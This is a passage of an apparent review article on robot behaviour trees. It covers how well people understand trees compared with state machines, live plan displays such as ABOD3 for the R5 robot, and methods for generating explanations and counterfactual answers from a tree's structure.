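Developers disagreed about whether trees also help people with less technical knowledge. 57% said trees had improved communication with others on their projects, and 43% noticed no difference. One respondent said less technical colleagues liked the visual display. Another found trees useful for talking to fellow developers but saw no effect on anyone else.

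These opinions come from people who already use trees, most of whom had worked in robotics for more than two years. Engineers who looked at trees and chose state machines instead would be missing from the survey. The question about understanding also didn't specify a comparison, so some respondents may have compared trees with state machines and others with ordinary program code. Respondents didn't have to read an unfamiliar tree and predict what the robot would do. People can believe they understand a system better without predicting it any better, as the experiments on felt understanding showed.

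### Large trees and distant checks

A developer who draws a tree has to decide how much of the robot's logic to put in it. Driving to the shelf could be one node, or it could be three nodes for looking up the location, planning a path and moving. Using three nodes shows more of what the robot does but makes the tree bigger.

In the survey, 84% of respondents said choosing the level of detail was difficult, and no level had majority support. One respondent complained that a lot of detail "tends to fragment and obfuscate rather than enable readability". Respondents split 43% to 43% on whether too much detail makes a tree harder to change and maintain. At the company, the industrial researcher found that the number of branches grew rapidly even for a short task with few alternatives.

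Ghzouli and colleagues recommend one respondent's rule of thumb of matching each node to a function that the robot's software already offers, such as "navigate to this position". This keeps the tree small but leaves more of the behaviour inside the nodes, where a reader of the drawing can't see it. A tree that is easy to read may therefore be less useful for predicting what the robot will do.

Large trees also place actions far from the conditions that can interrupt them. A respondent described working deep in one branch while having to watch for checks "all the way on the other side of the tree". The delivery robot's tree is small enough that anyone looking at "Put down parcel" can also see the battery check. If the tree had 80 nodes, like the largest one Iovino and colleagues built, the check might be off the screen.

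The same respondent thought that hierarchical state machines probably scale better. Ghzouli and colleagues explain that a transition attached to a group of states in such a machine applies to every state in the group, whereas developers of trees often have to add conditions to several branches by hand. However, four respondents said that trees had scaled better than state machines in their own work. Of those asked whether trees scale well as systems become more complex, 48% agreed, 19% disagreed and 32% were neutral.

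### Controlled comparisons

Few controlled experiments have compared how well people understand behaviour trees and state machines. Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*, say that nobody had previously evaluated how either form affects end users who specify a robot's tasks. Their participants, who were undergraduates according to Ghzouli and colleagues, worked with behaviour trees in Groot and with state machines in FlexBE.

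Participants rated both behaviour trees and state machines above the midpoint of a five-point scale for comprehension. State machines scored marginally higher for comprehension and slightly higher for usability. The tasks participants specified were about equally correct in both forms. Dragule and colleagues concluded that end users need basic training in both, as well as in programming and robotics.

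The experiment doesn't support the idea that behaviour trees are inherently easier for beginners. It doesn't establish that state machines are easier either, because each form came with its own software. FlexBE may have scored higher for usability because of its menus or tutorials. The comprehension scores are self-ratings, so they measure how well people felt they understood.

Beginners may have difficulty partly because of the words inside the nodes. Dragule (2026), in *Programming Robots for Activities of Everyday Life*, examined 30 programs for specifying robot tasks and found that they were built around ideas from robotics and programming, not those of their intended users. Someone who doesn't know what "plan path" means will struggle with it in either a behaviour tree or a state machine.

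Researchers have tested comprehension more directly for other ways of programming reactive systems. *A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants* describes an experiment in which 109 engineering students each worked with one of two styles of program. They had to work out how a system would behave, spot where it departed from its requirements, and infer requirements from a finished program. Students who used the older style were generally more accurate and more confident.

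A similar experiment could compare trees, state machines and ranked rule lists that control the same robot. The questions asked would affect the result. Asking what the robot does at 25% battery with a parcel in its gripper would probably favour the tree or the rule list. Asking which actions can follow "Go to customer" would probably favour the state machine.

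## Does watching a robot's plan as it runs help people understand it?

A drawing of a controller can show every action a robot might take, but not which one it is taking now. Software can add this by highlighting each part of the plan as it runs. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested such a display in two experiments. People who saw it described a small robot's behaviour much more accurately than people who only watched the robot. It is less clear why the display helped, because it combined readable labels, live timing and a ranked structure.

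### The R5 robot and its plan

The robot, R5, is a cheap tracked vehicle that searches a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. Its moving head carries an ultrasonic sensor that measures the distance to obstacles and an infrared sensor that picks up body heat. Other infrared sensors at its corners detect nearby objects.

A reactive plan with six goals, known as drives, controls R5. Wortham and colleagues list them from highest priority to lowest:

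| Drive | What triggers it | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | R5 is near an obstacle and has gone long enough without sleeping | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for instance because R5 is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles |
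| Detect Human | R5 senses heat near an obstacle and has travelled some distance since it last found a person | Moves about and flashes coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors detect something close | Backs away and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | R5 is not sleeping | Drives around, steering away from obstacles |

Suppose R5 is roaming and approaches someone standing still. Its head senses an obstacle and heat, so Detect Human interrupts Roam and the lights start to flash. The lights encourage the person to move in front of the robot, which keeps triggering the heat sensor and confirms that someone is there.

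Although Sleep is at the top of the list, its priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept. Someone who read the list as a fixed ranking would wrongly expect R5 to fall asleep every time it came near a wall.

Instinct, the program that runs the plan, reports on every element as it runs, including whether the element is in progress, has succeeded or has failed. R5 sends these reports over wi-fi to a computer, where a second program, ABOD3, draws the plan and highlights the elements in use. ABOD3 can do this live or in sync with a recorded video. The researchers hid most of the steps beneath the drives, so viewers mainly saw the names of the six drives.

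### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute online video of R5 in a pen with various objects and a researcher, filmed from both ends of the pen and from the robot itself. The researchers had divided the participants into two groups with similar numbers of programmers and a similar mix of men and women. One group, of 23 people, saw a version that also included the ABOD3 display, without any explanation of it.

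Participants then described in their own words the robot's task, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know which group each answer came from scored it 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy. The team excluded the question about stopping because people had understood it in different ways, so the highest possible total was 6.

The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adults watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor showed the ABOD3 display during some periods and was switched off during others. Visitors could keep watching while they filled in the questionnaire.

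| Result | Online: no display | Online: display | Science centre: no display | Science centre: display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display improved descriptions by about 0.9 standard deviations in each experiment (p = 0.0065 online and p = 0.0013 at the science centre). That is a large effect, given that people saw the diagram for only a few minutes and nobody had explained it to them. Scores also varied more among people who saw the display, which suggests that it helped some a lot and others hardly at all.

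At the science centre, people who saw the display were much more likely to say they understood what the robot was trying to do. People who saw it online were barely more likely to say so, even though their descriptions improved as much as those at the science centre.

The science-centre result is weaker evidence than its smaller p-value suggests. Visitors' groups depended on when they came, and those who saw the display were on average eight years younger and more often had a degree in science or engineering (9 of 27 versus 5 of 28). These differences are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the online study found a similar gain with matched groups. The scoring is also unclear. The researchers reworded the question about stopping and included it this time, which should raise the maximum to 8, but they still report scores out of 6.

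Only one person marked the answers, so the scores were not checked against a second marker's. The marker did not know who had seen the display, but someone who had read "Detect Human" on it could easily score well by repeating those words, without understanding much else. Neither experiment measured trust or asked people to predict what R5 would do next.

### What viewers still got wrong

Even with the display, the average score was little more than half the maximum. Wortham and colleagues report that many people who had seen the display, including some with science or engineering degrees, still misunderstood the robot. One suggested it was making a 3D map and might then throw something into a bucket. Another thought it might be "finding certain colours". People seem to have made up explanations based on whatever objects were in the pen.

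Sleep was especially hard to recognise. ABOD3 highlighted the sleep drive whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, yet only one online viewer who saw the display said it had stopped to sleep. Many others thought the question was about the short pauses in which R5 scans its surroundings. At the science centre, the reworded question specified the stops when all the lights go out, but only six people answered it correctly.

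Wortham and colleagues expected people who could see the robot's workings to be less inclined to describe it in human terms. But online, people who saw the display were more likely to say the robot was thinking. The researchers suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy and were surprised by how many decisions it takes. The online result was only just significant (p = 0.050), though, and the smaller difference at the science centre could easily be chance (p = 0.50).

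### Labels, timing or structure?

The name "Detect Human" is almost enough to answer all three questions that counted towards the online score. It describes the robot's task, and because ABOD3 highlights it while the coloured lights are flashing, viewers can also tell why they are flashing. They can then guess that the researcher is in the pen for the robot to find. They don't need to know that Detect Human ranks above Emergency Avoid, or even that the drives are ranked.

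A simple caption with the name of the current drive might therefore have worked just as well. Wortham and colleagues compared the full display only with no display at all. To find out which part matters, an experiment would need versions that each leave something out:

| Version | Readable labels | Live timing | Ranked structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption with the current drive's name | Yes | Yes | No |
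| Printed list of the six drives in order | Yes | No | Yes |
| Live plan with the drives named A to F | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full display | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It would also need questions that people can answer only from the structure. For example, what does R5 do when it has travelled far enough to look for a person again and senses both heat ahead and an obstacle at its corner? People who had seen the ranking could work out that the answer is Detect Human, but people who had seen only captions would have to guess unless they had already watched this happen.

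Even if captions turned out to be enough, explicit control structures would still help produce them. Unlike a neural network, R5's planner already has a name for each drive and a record of when it runs.

People also rate a robot as more transparent when they can see its plan as a plain list of steps, without a ranking of goals. In *SHRIMP* (2026), users entered a household task, such as setting the table, and the system turned it into a sequence of basic actions. They rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit this sequence than when they saw no plan (p = 0.026). Some said the sequence showed them where the robot's plan differed from what they had asked for. Being able to edit the plan may have contributed to the higher ratings, and the ratings measure only how transparent the system felt.

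### The same plan on a phone

Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues turned ABOD3 into a phone app (*Improving Robot Transparency*, 2019). The user points the phone's camera at R5, and the app draws the plan beside the robot on the screen. At first it shows only the drives, numbered by priority, and tapping one reveals the steps beneath it. The researchers tested the app with 45 people over five days, and about half of them used it while they watched the robot. *Robots That Make Sense* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham, 2019) describes the location as an open public space at the University of Bath.

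The paper is inconsistent about which group used the app. It was Group 1 according to the description of the method, but Group 2 according to the results. The results are more likely to be right, since people in Group 2 wrote about detecting humans and avoiding obstacles, which the names of the drives would suggest to someone using the app. The figures below therefore treat Group 2 as the app users.

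The evidence on understanding is much weaker here than in the earlier experiments. Rotsidis and colleagues asked people what they thought the robot was doing, but they quote a random selection of answers instead of scoring them all. One app user wrote that R5 was "trying to detect humans", while people without the app wrote that it was processing data or behaving randomly. However, people in both groups answered "Occasionally taking pictures", though R5 has no camera for recording.

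This study did examine trust, although there was no strong reason to expect a display to increase it. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) point out that someone who can see what a robot is doing may need to trust it less. They also hypothesize that transparency could make a companion robot less useful, because people may feel less companionship with a machine once they understand how it works.

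When asked whether they would trust a robot like R5 in their home, 17 of 20 app users said yes, compared with 11 of 20 people without the app. Rotsidis and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.038) and conclude that the app increases trust. However, the difference would not be significant if one more app user had answered no. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the same answers.

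It is also unclear what people meant when they said they would trust the robot. Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app reassured people that R5 was not recording them, but this can hardly be true of the app user who thought it took pictures. The study found no difference between people with and without the app in whether they felt safe interacting with the robot. Since everyone watched the same robot, the study can't show whether the app would lower trust in one that worked badly.

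There was no sign in the ratings that the app made R5 less appealing. On five-point scales, app users rated it as more alive (3.27 compared with 2.39), livelier (4.14 compared with 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 compared with 3.17) than the other group did. They rated its intelligence almost the same and were no more likely to say it was thinking. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in which people may have attributed more agency to the robot Pepper when it displayed its goals. Neither study tested companionship over weeks or months, when Wortham and Theodorou's concern would matter most.

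A diagram may not be the best way to show a plan. Wortham and Theodorou planned to compare diagrams with written and spoken statements about what the robot was doing. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), participants given both visual and auditory feedback said the visual feedback did more to help them understand the robot's plan and trust it. These are again participants' own ratings rather than a test of their understanding.

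### A robot architecture designed for beginners

*Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on what a live display adds for people who already have an explanation of the robot. The researchers showed people videos of interactions that had gone wrong and asked what had caused the problem. Some participants first watched a video about how the robot worked, some saw a display of its internal states during the interaction, some had both and some had neither. The researchers concluded that explaining technical concepts can improve people's mental models, but only about a third of participants could detect errors that came from how the robot's state machine worked.

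The group then designed a simpler controller called FAMILIAR. *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of it with 81 people. FAMILIAR groups behaviours into "interaction protocols", each with a goal and a priority. A behaviour can run when its conditions hold and any behaviours that must come before it have finished. Only one runs at a time, so that users have one thing to follow.

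Participants had up to 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot three regions of an apartment. For each region, they had to move an on-screen figure representing them into the robot's sight, type a command to make the robot follow, lead it to the region and tell it that they had arrived.

All participants first watched an eight-minute video about the controller and had a labelled diagram of it on screen. For some, the diagram also showed current sensor values and used colours to mark which conditions held and which behaviour was running. Some participants built the interaction protocol beforehand by following a tutorial, while the others watched a video of the finished protocol. Afterwards, everyone answered multiple-choice questions about the controller.

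| Group | People | Correct answers about behaviours | Taught all three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static diagram | 20 | 35% | 65% |
| Live diagram | 21 | 45% | 81% |
| Static diagram, built the protocol | 20 | 70% | 60% |
| Live diagram, built the protocol | 20 | 58% | 60% |

The live diagram did not significantly improve any measure of knowledge. Building the protocol significantly improved scores, both across all questions (p = 0.006) and on those about behaviours (p = 0.002). Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%. People who had only the video and the static diagram averaged 39% across all questions, which suggests they had learned very little about the controller.

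These results fit the idea that labels accounted for much of the improvement in people's descriptions in the R5 experiments, where the display gave them the names of the drives for the first time. In the FAMILIAR study, everyone already had the names and the structure, and adding live timing made no measurable difference to their knowledge. The comparison is only suggestive because the tests were so different. R5's viewers described what they had seen the robot do, whereas FAMILIAR's users answered questions about concepts such as preconditions and had also had a task to complete.

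With the live diagram, 17 of 21 people succeeded, compared with 13 of 20 with the static one, but this difference could easily be chance (chi-square test, p ≈ 0.25). Among people who completed the task, those with the live diagram moved out of the robot's sight 6.7 times on average, compared with 9.2 times for the others (p = 0.068), which is another hint that the live diagram helped.

Hindemith and colleagues also found that people who completed the task knew more about the controller, and conclude that this knowledge improves interaction. However, participants took the knowledge test after working with the robot, so those who succeeded may have learned more while doing the task. Building the protocol increased knowledge but not success. The difficulty of building it may have hidden a benefit, since 14 of the 18 people who failed to teach a single region were in the groups that had to build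 it, and some ran out of time or never finished building. The study did not measure trust, and ratings of the robot's likeability and intelligence did not differ between the groups.

Many of the people who failed talked to the robot as if it were a chatbot. Others got it to follow them to a region but never told it that they had arrived. A live diagram could help with this second mistake because it shows unmet conditions in red. Users could see that the robot was still waiting for something, even if they learned nothing about how the controller works.

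## How can a robot answer "why" questions from its behaviour tree?

A delivery robot's customer is unlikely to have a diagram of its controller or the training to follow one. But she can ask the robot a question, and software can find the answer in the behaviour tree, so only a program needs to be able to read the tree.

The simplest programs of this kind read out node names. They can report what the robot is doing and which task that belongs to, but not why it turned round before reaching the customer. To answer that, a program has to work out what would have made the robot act differently.

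### Reading answers off the tree

*Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2021) sorts the nodes of a tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. In its main example, the goal of a wheeled robot with one arm is to build a kit of gearbox parts. One subgoal is to go and pick up a screw. A step towards that is detecting the screw, and one action within that step is raising the robot's torso.

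The program skips nodes that would mean little to a listener, such as decorators that retry a failed action, and looks up its answers in the rest. Suppose the delivery robot's designer names the root "serve customers" and marks each of the three branches as a subgoal. While the robot drives to a customer, the program would produce these answers:

| Question | Where the program looks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
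| What are you doing? | The running node | "I go to customer." |
| Why are you doing this? | The nearest named node above it with a different name | "I go to customer in order to deliver." |
| What is your subgoal? | The nearest node above it marked as a subgoal | "My subgoal is to deliver." |
| What is your goal? | The root | "My overall goal is to serve customers." |
| How do you achieve your subgoal? | The named nodes below the subgoal | "1. holding parcel. 2. go to customer. 3. put down parcel." |

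The grammar is rough because Han and colleagues left the wording to other software. They also let condition nodes return Running, because a real robot may take time to check something, such as whether its arm can reach a screw. The robot should be able to report that it is checking.

### What the names leave out

Suppose the battery runs low and the robot turns back to its charger. If the customer asks why, the program answers, "I charge in order to recharge." In one of Han and colleagues' own examples, a simulated taxi gives a similarly circular answer, "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger."

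A better name for the branch, such as "keep the battery charged", would improve the answer, but the answer still wouldn't mention that the battery is low. The program looks only at the nodes above Charge, and the condition that triggered the charging, "Battery below 30%?", is beside Charge in the tree.

The program also does not distinguish between sequences and fallbacks when it lists steps. If the customer asks how the robot achieves its overall goal, the program lists recharging, delivering and fetching as three steps, although they are alternatives in order of priority and the robot fetches a parcel before it delivers one.

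When someone asks what went wrong, the program searches up the tree from the running node until it finds a retry in progress or a fallback whose first child failed. It then reports the action or condition that failed. For example, the gearbox robot can say that it could not detect part of a machine because it failed to raise its torso.

This works well in the gearbox robot's tree, where fallbacks hold backup plans. But the delivery robot's root is a fallback that sets priorities, so when one of its branches fails, it usually means only that the robot doesn't need that branch at the moment. If the program climbed to the root during an ordinary delivery, it would report a fault because "Battery below 30%?" had failed, even though the battery was fine. The program avoids this false alarm by stopping at the subgoal, but it also misses real faults. If a pallet blocked the dock, Charge would fail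 and the robot would set off for the customer on a low battery, but if asked, it would answer that nothing was wrong.

Some reasons for a robot's behaviour are not in its tree. The simulated taxi takes a detour to reach its passenger because one toll costs more than three extra moves. When asked why it is moving right, it answers that it is navigating to the passenger, which would also be true on the shorter route. Han and colleagues suggest placing the taxi's tree beside a tree of the route the person expected and highlighting the differences. This would show where the routes diverge, but not why, because the costs that explain the detour are in the method that planned the route.

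### Trees that contain their own reasons

A designer can put more of the reasons into the tree by building it backwards from the robot's goal, as Iovino and colleagues' planner did for the cube-fetching robot. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) describes how software generates such backward-chained trees from a list of each action's preconditions and a list of the actions that can make each condition true.

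Ögren and Alfredson (2023), in *Creating Trustworthy AI for UAS Using Labeled Backchained Behavior Trees*, apply the idea to uncrewed aircraft. A tree of this kind for the delivery robot might look like this:

```
Root (sequence)
├─ Make sure battery is at least 30% (fallback)
│   ├─ Battery at least 30%?
│   └─ Charge
└─ Make sure customer has parcel (fallback)
    ├─ Customer has parcel?
    └─ Hand over (sequence)
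        ├─ Make sure robot holds parcel (fallback)
        │   ├─ Holding parcel?
        │   └─ Fetch (sequence)
        │       ├─ Make sure robot is at shelf (fallback)
        │       │   ├─ At shelf?
        │       │   └─ Go to shelf
        │       └─ Pick up parcel
        ├─ Make sure robot is at customer (fallback)
        │   ├─ At customer?
        │   └─ Go to customer
        └─ Put down parcel
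```

The node above Charge now names the condition that charging is meant to achieve. A program can therefore read that node and answer that the robot is charging to make sure its battery is at least 30%. If someone asks why the robot is going to the shelf, the program can answer in the same way that it needs to be there to get a parcel. If they ask why it needs the parcel, the next answer is that it has to give the parcel to the customer.

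The drawback is that the tree becomes much larger, and rewriting an existing tree in this form can change what the robot does. If the dock is blocked, the original tree sends the robot out to work on a low battery. In the new tree, Charge fails, so the root sequence fails and the robot stops. That may be safer, but a designer who only wanted better explanations might not expect it.

The answers still cover only what the robot is doing. The customer wants to know why it went to the charger when she expected it to come to her, and no node above Charge refers to her. Miller and other researchers on explanation call this a contrastive question, because it asks why one thing happened (the fact) instead of what the person expected (the foil).

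### Searching for a change that would produce the foil

Love and colleagues answer contrastive questions, such as "Why did the robot do A instead of B?", by testing what would have made the robot do B. Their software needs a record of what happened and a causal model of the robot's decisions, and it searches through possible changes.

The record contains every change in the robot's situation and the result of every node that runs. Suppose that the delivery robot is holding a parcel when its battery reaches 25%. For one tick, the record would include:

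```
Battery level          25%
Holding parcel         yes
Battery below 30%?     Success
Charge                 Running
Recharge               Running
Deliver, Fetch         did not run
```

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. A program can use it to set one variable to a chosen value and calculate what would follow. Love and colleagues' software creates variables for whether each node ran and what it returned. For action nodes, it also creates variables for the selected action. It takes the rules that connect nodes directly from the tree. For example, Deliver runs only if Recharge returned Failure, and Go to customer runs only if "Holding parcel?" returned Success.

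The tree does not show how these nodes depend on the world, so the designer has to list what each leaf reads, what it can change and which actions it can choose. For example, "Battery below 30%?" reads the battery level, while "Pick up parcel" changes whether the robot is holding a parcel. The designer also supplies a model of how facts about the world affect each other, such as how travelling further drains the battery more.

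Some nodes change values that later nodes read. The software therefore keeps separate variables for the battery level before and after an action within the same tick. Without them, the battery level could appear to be its own cause.

A query has the form why(*A*, *B*), where *A* is the fact and *B* is the foil. The customer's question, "Why go to the charger rather than the customer?", becomes:

```
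A:  Charge ran,          Go to customer did not run
B:  Charge did not run,  Go to customer ran
```

The software restores the recorded situation and finds every variable that could have influenced these two nodes. It changes one variable at a time, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether the foil comes true. Some of the changes it would try are:

| Change | What would follow | Does it produce the foil? |
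|---|---|---|
| Battery level from 25% to 60% | The battery check fails, so Recharge fails and Deliver starts. The robot has a parcel, so Go to customer runs. | Yes |
| Battery check from Success to Failure | The same as at 60% | Yes |
| Holding parcel from yes to no | The battery check still succeeds and Charge still runs. | No |
| Charge from Running to Failure | Go to customer runs, but so does Charge. | No |
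| Recharge does not run | Recharge returns no result. The root moves on only after a Failure, so neither action runs. | No |

The robot could therefore answer, "I'm going to the charger because my battery is at 25%. If it were at 60%, I'd be going to you." The search also ruled out the parcel as a reason, since the robot would have gone to charge with or without it.

If no single change works, the software tries pairs of changes, then larger combinations up to a set limit. For example, a robot with an empty gripper and 25% battery would go to the customer only if both were different. The search stops at the smallest number of changes that works and returns every explanation of that size.

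The customer can then ask why the battery was at 25%. Suppose the robot began the day fully charged and has since driven 1,500 metres, using one percentage point of charge every 20 metres. If the designer's model includes this relationship, the software can trace the low battery to the distance driven. It can also follow causes back through earlier ticks, because each tick starts with the values the previous one left.

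### Correct answers that a person may not want

Every answer from this search is valid in the sense that making the change in the model produces the foil, but many are unhelpful. In Love and colleagues' five-node example, a question about why one branch failed has eight possible explanations. When someone asks why a node ran, some answers are only that the nodes above it ran.

The wording of the query also affects the answers. If the customer asks only, "Why aren't you coming to me?", the foil is that Go to customer runs, whether or not Charge runs too. The software would add that Charge did not fail, because the robot would have gone to her if the dock had been blocked. Under Love and colleagues' rules, it would also add that "Holding parcel?" did not return Success. This is true because the check never ran, but the customer might conclude that the robot had dropped her parcel.

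A counterfactual also doesn't necessarily reveal the rule behind the decision. The software reduces continuous quantities such as battery level to a limited number of values. If it tried only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the lowest value that would send the robot to the customer would be 50%. She might reasonably conclude that the robot charges below 50%, but anyone who read the tree would see the real threshold.

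Love and colleagues suggest filtering the explanations, for instance by keeping those that describe likely situations or changes a person could make. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) generated counterfactual explanations for smart environments, some of which proposed specific changes that would resolve the situation. But when people couldn't change any of the relevant conditions, the counterfactual explanation differed from an ordinary causal one only in its wording.

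### How Love and colleagues tested the search

To test whether the software finds the true cause of a decision, Love and colleagues ran a behaviour tree twice in simulation, changing one variable between the runs. They found the first point at which the robot behaved differently and asked the software why. They counted a set of explanations as correct only if it included the variable they had changed.

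| Test | Comparisons | Behaviour differed | Changed variable found | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees with 2 to 8 leaves | 1,800 | 687 | 687 | 0.03 s | 0.37 s |
| Robot running a memory exercise | 200 | 196 | 196 | 0.52 s | 1.30 s |

In the memory exercise, a robot shows a simulated person sequences of symbols to repeat. It adjusts the difficulty of the sequences and decides when to encourage the person and when to stop. Its tree has 33 nodes, and the causal model has 177 variables. Love and colleagues compared a typical simulated person with others who were frustrated, inattentive or slow to react, or who had a poor memory.

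The search should get a perfect score in these tests as long as the model matches the simulation, because it tries every change to a single variable, and one such change was enough to alter the robot's behaviour in each comparison. Love and colleagues wrote the model for the memory exercise to match the simulation's rules. The tests are therefore good evidence that the search works and is fast enough for conversation, but they don't show how well it would work with a designer's imperfect model of a real person or building.

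The score also doesn't reflect how many other explanations came with the right one, and a long list would be impractical for a robot to read aloud. In the memory exercise, the software returned about 10 explanations on average and as many as 37. For the person with a poor memory, the average was about 19.

### Comparison with language models

A language model can answer the same questions without a causal search, by reading the tree and the robot's log as text. Love and colleagues tested this with Phi-4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model received descriptions of the task, the tree and the causal relationships in the environment, plus the robot's full log and examples of correct explanations. One prompt asked for a single reason, and another for several explanations with counterfactuals.

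| Method | Included the changed variable | Runs that cited a nonexistent variable | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | None | 0.5 s |
| Phi-4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| Phi-4, several explanations | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, several explanations | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

Some of the nonexistent variables were only slightly misnamed, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others had no connection to the tree or the task.

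The first column favours the search, because it could return dozens of explanations, while a model giving one reason had one chance to name the changed variable. Love and colleagues also counted how often the models' reasons were valid causes, whether or not they named the changed variable. When DeepSeek-R1 gave one reason, it was valid 59% of the time. Even then, it gave the variable's correct value only 58% of the time.

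These results are a poor guide to what language models can do now, because both models were small and today's leading models are far more capable. Love and colleagues also acknowledge that splitting the job among several language-model agents might work better than their single prompt. They expect invented reasons and slow answers to remain problems, but they did not test that. A stronger model might explain nearly every decision correctly, but a listener would still need a way to check its answer. The causal search provides that check by rerunning the decision with the proposed change.

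The two methods can also work together. Love and colleagues suggest using a language model to turn a customer's question into a formal query and to summarise the resulting explanations. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes giving a language model the robot's tree in Han and colleagues' format of goals, subgoals, steps and actions. The explanation is then only as faithful as the model's wording. Even if the search finds that the battery was at 25%, the model could still tell the customer that the robot was busy.

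### What the designer has to supply

An incomplete causal model can produce incomplete explanations without warning. Suppose the delivery robot's designer forgets to list the battery level as an input to the "Battery below 30%?" check. The software can still explain that the robot is charging because the check succeeded, but it will never mention the battery level. A designer could avoid such gaps by assuming that every node might read and change everything, but this would make the search much larger.

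Even a careful designer may struggle to list every connection. Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues point out in *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees* that practical trees often contain hidden relationships between nodes. One node may depend on data from another, or the hardware may require actions to happen in a certain order. The tree's structure doesn't show these relationships, so the software can't extract them from it.

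Size is another concern, because the search grows quickly when an explanation needs several changes. For *N* variables that can each take *R* other values, the number of combinations of *D* changes is:

C(*N*, *D*) × *R*ᴰ

The memory exercise has 177 variables. If each had five other values, there would be 885 possible single changes and 389,400 possible pairs of changes. The search is usually smaller because the software skips variables that could not have affected the answer. In Love and colleagues' tests, it never tried more than 545 changes.

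The method also assumes that nodes are deterministic, meaning they always respond the same way to the same inputs. A real gripper might pick up a parcel on one attempt and drop it on the next, so rerunning "Pick up parcel" would not reliably show what would have happened. Love and colleagues propose using probabilities to handle this in future. Their software so far covers only sequences and fallbacks, not parallel nodes or decorators.

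### What the tree adds

Finding counterfactuals does not require a readable tree, because an engineer can also change a neural network's inputs and run it again. If the network sends the robot to the customer at 60% battery but to the charger at 25%, the battery level helps explain the decision.

The tree also supplies the steps between the battery reading and the action. The software can report that the battery check succeeded and that this kept the robot from reaching the Deliver branch. It can also answer questions about these steps, such as why Recharge did not fail. In a neural network, the steps between input and output don't have names like "Holding parcel?" or simple rules for what happens next.

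Since the search runs the robot's own nodes, it also avoids the main weakness of a surrogate model, whose output may differ from that of the controller it imitates. With a complete model and deterministic nodes, the explanations are faithful to the decision, but they may still be wrong about the world. For example, if a faulty gauge reads 25%, "because my battery is at 25%" correctly explains why the robot turned round, even if the battery is nearly full.

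Explicit structure therefore lets a robot compute faithful explanations, even for people who could not read the tree themselves. Those explanations may not help users, though. Neither Han and colleagues nor Love and colleagues tested theirs on users, and in *ACTER* (2024), counterfactual explanations of a simulated car's crashes did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

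## Do explanations drawn from the structure improve understanding and trust?

When a robot fails at a task, the people nearby need to know what to fix. A behaviour tree records which node failed, so a program can easily report it. In the largest experiment on such messages discussed here, naming the failed action made people trust the robot more but did little to help them work out what had gone wrong. Naming the cause helped much more, but the robot could do this only because its designers had added nodes that checked for likely causes.

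### Three ways to report a failure

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, filmed a one-armed wheeled robot helping to assemble a kit of gearbox parts. The robot had to drive to a bin, pick up a screw and place it in a caddy. An experimenter made the robot fail by leaving the bin empty, moving the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or placing the caddy out of reach.

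The robot then spoke one of three messages. The last column shows each template applied to the delivery robot when a pallet blocks its charging dock.

| Message | Template | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | I could not complete my task. | "I could not complete my task." |
| Failed action | I could not [subgoal] because I was not able to [action]. | "I could not recharge because I was not able to charge." |
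| Cause | [Problem], so I will not be able to [subgoal]. | "The dock is blocked, so I will not be able to recharge." |

Each of the 186 participants watched three videos online that together covered all three messages and all three failures. After each video, they chose the cause of the failure from a list, rated their confidence in that answer, and rated the robot's intelligence and trustworthiness.

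The experiment tests which information from a robot's behaviour tree is worth passing on to people. It can't show whether people trust a robot more because it has a tree, since a tree controlled the robot in every video.

### How the robot knew the cause

The failed-action message uses only node names, much like Han and colleagues' method for questioning a behaviour tree. LeMasurier and colleagues point out that this may not be enough, because the same failed action can have different causes that need different fixes. If a robot fails to pick up a screw, a helper should move the bin if the screw is too far away, but clear the robot's view if something is blocking it.

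To find the cause, they added nodes called assumption checkers, which monitor whether the assumptions behind an action are true. Cao (2024) describes such checkers as functions that turn a robot's sensor readings into a yes-or-no answer or a numerical score. Each checker in the gearbox robot's tree also has a description that the robot can include in its message.

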